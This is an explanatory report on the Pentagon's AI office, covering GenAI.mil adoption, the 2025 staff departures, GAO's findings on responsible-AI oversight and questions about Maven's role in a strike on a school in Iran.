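According to CDO Magazine, Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology developers to test new ways of fighting with AI, and Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to help manage battles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy was the department's third of its kind in four years. It also reported an order to make data centrally available for AI, which continued Martell's work. As the headline indicates, the strategy left out ethics. The omission did not repeal the 2020 principles, but it showed how far they had fallen as a priority.

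Defense One's most informative report on GenAI.mil is Tucker's (2026) *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, published on August 31, 2026. It reported that the site was adding ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. The work began in February, and in June OpenAI expected to finish by early July. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for the model, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. A former defense official involved in such tests called the process "arduous."

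OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat, but they spoke anonymously, so it would be hard to hold them to that. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) credited Defense One's reporting. But Tucker wrote, in a story Nextgov also ran, that the Pentagon had not announced a deployment of xAI's model. The Pentagon had announced one by that evening, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) gave a fuller account.

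The Pentagon has published many user counts for GenAI.mil, and they don't all measure the same thing. In February it told DefenseScoop that 1.1 million different people had used the site. The Department of War reported a running total of 1.6 million in June, and Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million by early July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Someone who tried the site once in December would count toward all three totals. The department also reported "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months. Even 90 million prompts would average about 56 for each of the 1.6 million users, or roughly two a week.

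The site had a precedent in the Air Force's own chatbot, NIPRGPT, which attracted 700,000 users before it closed in December 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

The September figures are better evidence of adoption. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly count, which leaves out people who tried the site months ago and gave up. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, counted about one in six of the department's 3 million people as heavy users. That is a lot of people for a tool less than a year old, but the count doesn't show whether their work is better.

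Stanley's public warnings have mostly been about delay. At a cybersecurity conference in September, he said the old way of doing things was "the most risky course of action," according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). He said newer contracting methods had cut the time to choose a vendor from months to days. But the whole process, from inviting proposals to getting permission to run software on department networks, could still take 18 months. He was testing AI to speed up the approvals. That month he also rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament," Graham reported.

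### How Martell's warnings have held up

Martell's fear that people would trust AI too much looks well founded, though the evidence is indirect. About a week after GenAI.mil opened, sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had not yet released comprehensive guides or formal training. So staff were told to use an easy tool before they had much help judging its answers. By July 2026 the CDAO was at least teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents.

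Senior officials have praised AI for drafting the department's reports to Congress. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said it could do 200 hours of staff work in five hours, and another official, Jacob Glassman, said a team had told him that its AI-generated report was the best it had written in five years. But neither the time saved nor the team's opinion of its own report shows that the report is accurate. A search found no public count of how often staff have relied on a wrong answer.

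The Pentagon has dealt with part of Martell's complaint about safeguards, which concerned consumer chatbots. ChatGPT Mil runs separately from the commercial version and went through months of security testing. Skinner's old agency builds the environment for it, which fits Skinner's view that the department could meet the challenge. However, a model can pass every test for leaks and intruders and still give a confident wrong answer.

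Martell's doubts about automatic labeling no longer matter much, at least for office work. Commercial models arrive already trained, so someone using GenAI.mil to draft a memo doesn't need to label anything. Specialized military models can still need carefully labeled examples. Stanley's preference for licensing software, with updates during the license, could partly address the problem of stale models. It doesn't replace the monitoring Martell wanted, and the monthly measures Hegseth ordered for the seven projects track how fast they deploy AI. A search found no sign that a later chief took up Martell's appeal for detection tools.

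The office has made the most progress on moving data between commands. Every combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System, and Stanley told the September conference that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. He was still working to add supply, readiness and budget information. He said the war with Iran had shown that the department needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions.

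## Why critics call the office too slow or too loosely supervised

Some critics say the Pentagon takes too long to move AI from trials into regular use, and others say it checks its AI too little. The department's 2022 plan for responsible AI treated careful checking as a way to go faster, on the assumption that troops would adopt AI sooner if they had reason to trust it. "Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's term for rules, tests and training meant to keep AI lawful, reliable and under human judgment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined what became of the 2022 plan in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026.

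A search found only one Defense One article, from September 2025, on the office's staff losses and none on the GAO report. Most of the evidence comes from auditors and other outlets.

### Why prototypes stall

A prototype can work well for the unit that tried it and still never reach the rest of the force. Plumb and Horowitz called such cases "perpetually stalled prototypes."

Poor data is one reason. A trial may succeed because its designers picked a case where good data already existed, as the JAIC did when it started its maintenance project with the H-60 helicopter. Records for the next aircraft may be worse, or stored in a system the tool can't read. Hultz (2026), in *The Biggest Mistake the Pentagon Made in Early AI Adoption*, blamed the department for putting AI on top of fragmented, outdated data systems, a problem that affected every service. Craig Martell had already made data his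 priority when he ran the office.

A unit also needs people who can judge whether a tool works and keep it working. According to an earlier GAO audit described in DefenseScoop's *GAO urges Pentagon to better define and identify its AI workforce*, the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. Without that information, it can't tell how many specialists it lacks. In *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in 2026 that the department had launched new tools and created more than 100,000 AI agents in its rush to adopt AI, but was overlooking hiring.

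In June 2023, GAO warned that many parts of the Pentagon were acquiring AI without department-wide guidance, Inside Defense reported. In April 2026, GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* lists the problems GAO found, including scarce expertise, slow contracting methods, unclear costs and weak data rights. For example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share some mapping results with state partners because it had not secured the rights when it awarded the contract. Plumb had designed Open DAGIR to keep the Pentagon from having similar problems. GAO asked the Pentagon to systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, and the Pentagon agreed.

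Waterman (2021) reported in *JAIC Chief* that Michael Groen, who ran the JAIC in 2021, thought the biggest barriers were culture and process. Both are harder to audit than a contract. A search found no public count of how many of the office's prototypes reached regular use or how long they took, so the causes of delay are much better documented than its extent.

GenAI.mil is the officials' best answer to the criticism that the office is too slow. Defense One's *Pentagon CTO wants AI on every desktop in 6 to 9 months* (2025) reported Emil Michael's goal in September 2025, a month after he took over the office, of putting AI on all 3 million of the department's desktops within six to nine months. GenAI.mil opened three months later. Because it offered a finished commercial product, staff could start using it before the department had sorted out its data.

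The Pentagon later claimed a 1,775 percent increase in AI use, but fewer than half of its staff were using AI in June 2026, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). The increase means nearly 19 times as much use, which is less impressive if few people used AI to begin with. By September, however, GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in a single week, about two-thirds of the department, so the complaint that the Pentagon is slow is now out of date for office software.

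The argument is stronger for weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, used autonomous drones as its example. Mass-producing them would require a huge expansion of manufacturing and substitutes for Chinese parts, and those substitutes don't yet exist. The military would also have to redesign its doctrine, training and supply chains to use them well, and it might not have time once a major war had begun. The think tank expected software to spread more easily but still to run into technical limits and institutional inertia.

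In March 2026, Cameron Stanley told contractors that the department's earlier approach had been "piecemeal" and that it was now concentrating on delivery, according to GovConWire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026). The department set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its seven priority projects. War on the Rocks, a national security commentary site, argued that the demonstrations needed to show real capability and that releasing systems faster would achieve little if the department couldn't yet adopt them at scale.

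### The departures of 2025

Many of the people who might have moved prototypes into use left in the spring of 2025. In April, nearly all the staff of the Defense Digital Service said they were resigning. Chatterjee reports in *Pentagon’s ‘SWAT team of nerds’ resigns en masse* that they were under pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk.

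Eleven of the team's 14 employees planned to accept the government's deferred resignation offer, according to TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning*. The team's past work included technology for the withdrawal from Afghanistan and for sending aid to Ukraine. Its director, Jennifer Hay, who was also leaving, described the choice as "either we die quickly or we die slowly," according to a Politico report cited in The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE*.

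Many of the team's duties were to pass to the CDAO, its parent office since 2022, but the CDAO was losing people too. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* named several who had left by May, including Matt Strohmeyer, who had run the experiments in moving data between commands. The deputies for mission analytics and advanced command and control had also left, as had the acting deputy for acquisitions. The office had not publicly named replacements. An unnamed official told DefenseScoop that the office was "clearly in crisis." Social media posts and other public reports supported its account of the departures.

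The Pentagon would not say how many CDAO employees had taken the offers to leave. A defense official said many of the changes were meant to match staff to the office's functions. The official added that the departures showed the quality of the people who had worked there, but that doesn't explain who would do their jobs.

By September, Defense One was citing reports that the office had lost an estimated 60 percent of its workforce. A search found no official count to check this against. In the same article, Michael said that the office's move into his organization gave AI "a lot of muscle." He wanted the office to become a research body like the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which develops experimental technology, but denied that it would do less to put AI into use.

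The office also abolished its technology directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*, an official said this had "minimal mission impact" because every other directorate had its own technical staff. That arrangement is reasonable, since it puts engineers closer to the people who use their work. However, the official would not say where the directorate's employees, duties and money had gone, so outsiders can't tell whether the office redistributed its technical staff or lost them.

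The Pentagon may not have known the full effect of its civilian job cuts either. It eliminated about 78,000 positions in 2025, roughly a tenth of its civilian workforce, and GAO found that it had not evaluated how this affected readiness or workload, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

The office had four chiefs between January 2025 and January 2026, so Plumb's successors had to finish her generative AI pilots or drop them.

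Despite the losses, the office opened GenAI.mil that December, using a model Google had already built. Buying a chatbot takes far fewer engineers than developing one, but the office still needs its own people to check whether the AI is fit for military use.

### What GAO found about supervision

The office writes the policy and guidance for this work, and the services and agencies apply them to their own projects. The 2022 plan listed 64 efforts, including tools and procedures for applying the 2020 ethics principles throughout a system's life. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that 29 of the 64 were still incomplete in April 2026.

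A 2023 memo authorized the office to employ 10 people on responsible AI, including an ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three of those posts and was unlikely to fill more while it reorganized under Michael, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO report by the small news site Bot Mutiny.

The department also has a Responsible AI Working Council, set up in 2021 so that officials from different organizations can work through shared problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The office told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the council from meeting. But the office was starting its generative AI pilots during that time, and the services could have used the council's help.

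Four organizations told GAO that while the council was inactive, they ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration," Bot Mutiny reported. The Joint Staff had difficulty coordinating work under the 2022 plan. The Air Force, which was building its own oversight system, struggled to find out what others were doing. The council has resumed, but it has no charter to set its members' duties or how often they meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

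GAO also surveyed 10 organizations, including the Army, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The survey covered fewer than 3 percent of the 378 uses of AI the department had reported by February 2026, and GAO cautions against generalizing from it. Nine of the 10 organizations had at least begun to establish oversight bodies, which suggests that the services did not just wait for the office.

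NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes less reassuring answers about individual projects. Officials on six projects had identified risks in using them in operations, which is not damning in itself because careful teams look for risks. But four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the six tenets of responsible AI the department issued in 2021, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once they were in use.

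The answers about monitoring are probably the most worrying, given Martell's warning that every model is out of date by the time it arrives. But some projects were at an early stage, and their teams may not have planned that far ahead yet. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came from a memo, which does not have the force of a department instruction.

Some teams lacked the means to do better. A Marine Corps response said responsible AI tools weren't available for classified work. An Air Force response said companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. The 2020 principles call for methods and data sources that the department can audit, which is hard if the supplier keeps them secret.

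The Pentagon agreed by email to GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. By October 22 it had carried out neither, and it did not tell NPR when it would. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued more broadly for speed in a January speech. He complained that staffing and committees took months or years, and said the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment."

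The military learns which tools are useful by testing them, though Hegseth's argument has some force if a check delays a useful tool and finds nothing wrong. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI," because testing shows operators what a system can and can't do. GAO's recommendations were modest, and a charter and seven more staff would hardly slow down a department of 3 million people.

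Hegseth's January strategy also changed the emphasis on responsible AI. GAO noted that the strategy called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. If suppliers impose fewer limits, the department has to rely more on its own checks.

Jack Shanahan doubted in April 2025 that the Pentagon was ready to carry out those checks. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that it "is not well postured yet" to test AI or other constantly updated software, though he considered the military services the best in the world at testing. Hegseth also ordered cuts that would leave the Pentagon's weapons testing office, which is separate from the AI office, with 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The stated aim was to remove redundant work and save $300 million. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office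 May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argued that the department would have to rely on biased sources that had approved half-finished weapons before.

Hegseth's team for removing obstacles to AI can waive some testing rules, according to War on the Rocks. The January strategy also required the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release. Security testing of ChatGPT Mil still took months, so the push for speed has not removed every check.

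### Who runs Maven

An earlier version of the CDAO website named the heads of the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, as well as the deputies for warfighting and intelligence. The office removed all those names after it became the SIO. People who spoke to Vincent criticized the Pentagon for not saying who was running Maven.

Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, said that reorganizing is normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." Congress, suppliers and the troops who depend on the software need to know who is accountable for it. A former military official added that secrecy increases the risk of someone misusing the AI. Stanley gave an assurance that existing programs would continue, but it doesn't specify who is in charge of them.

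During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in November. Press accounts citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the public cannot yet tell whether Maven contributed to the strike.
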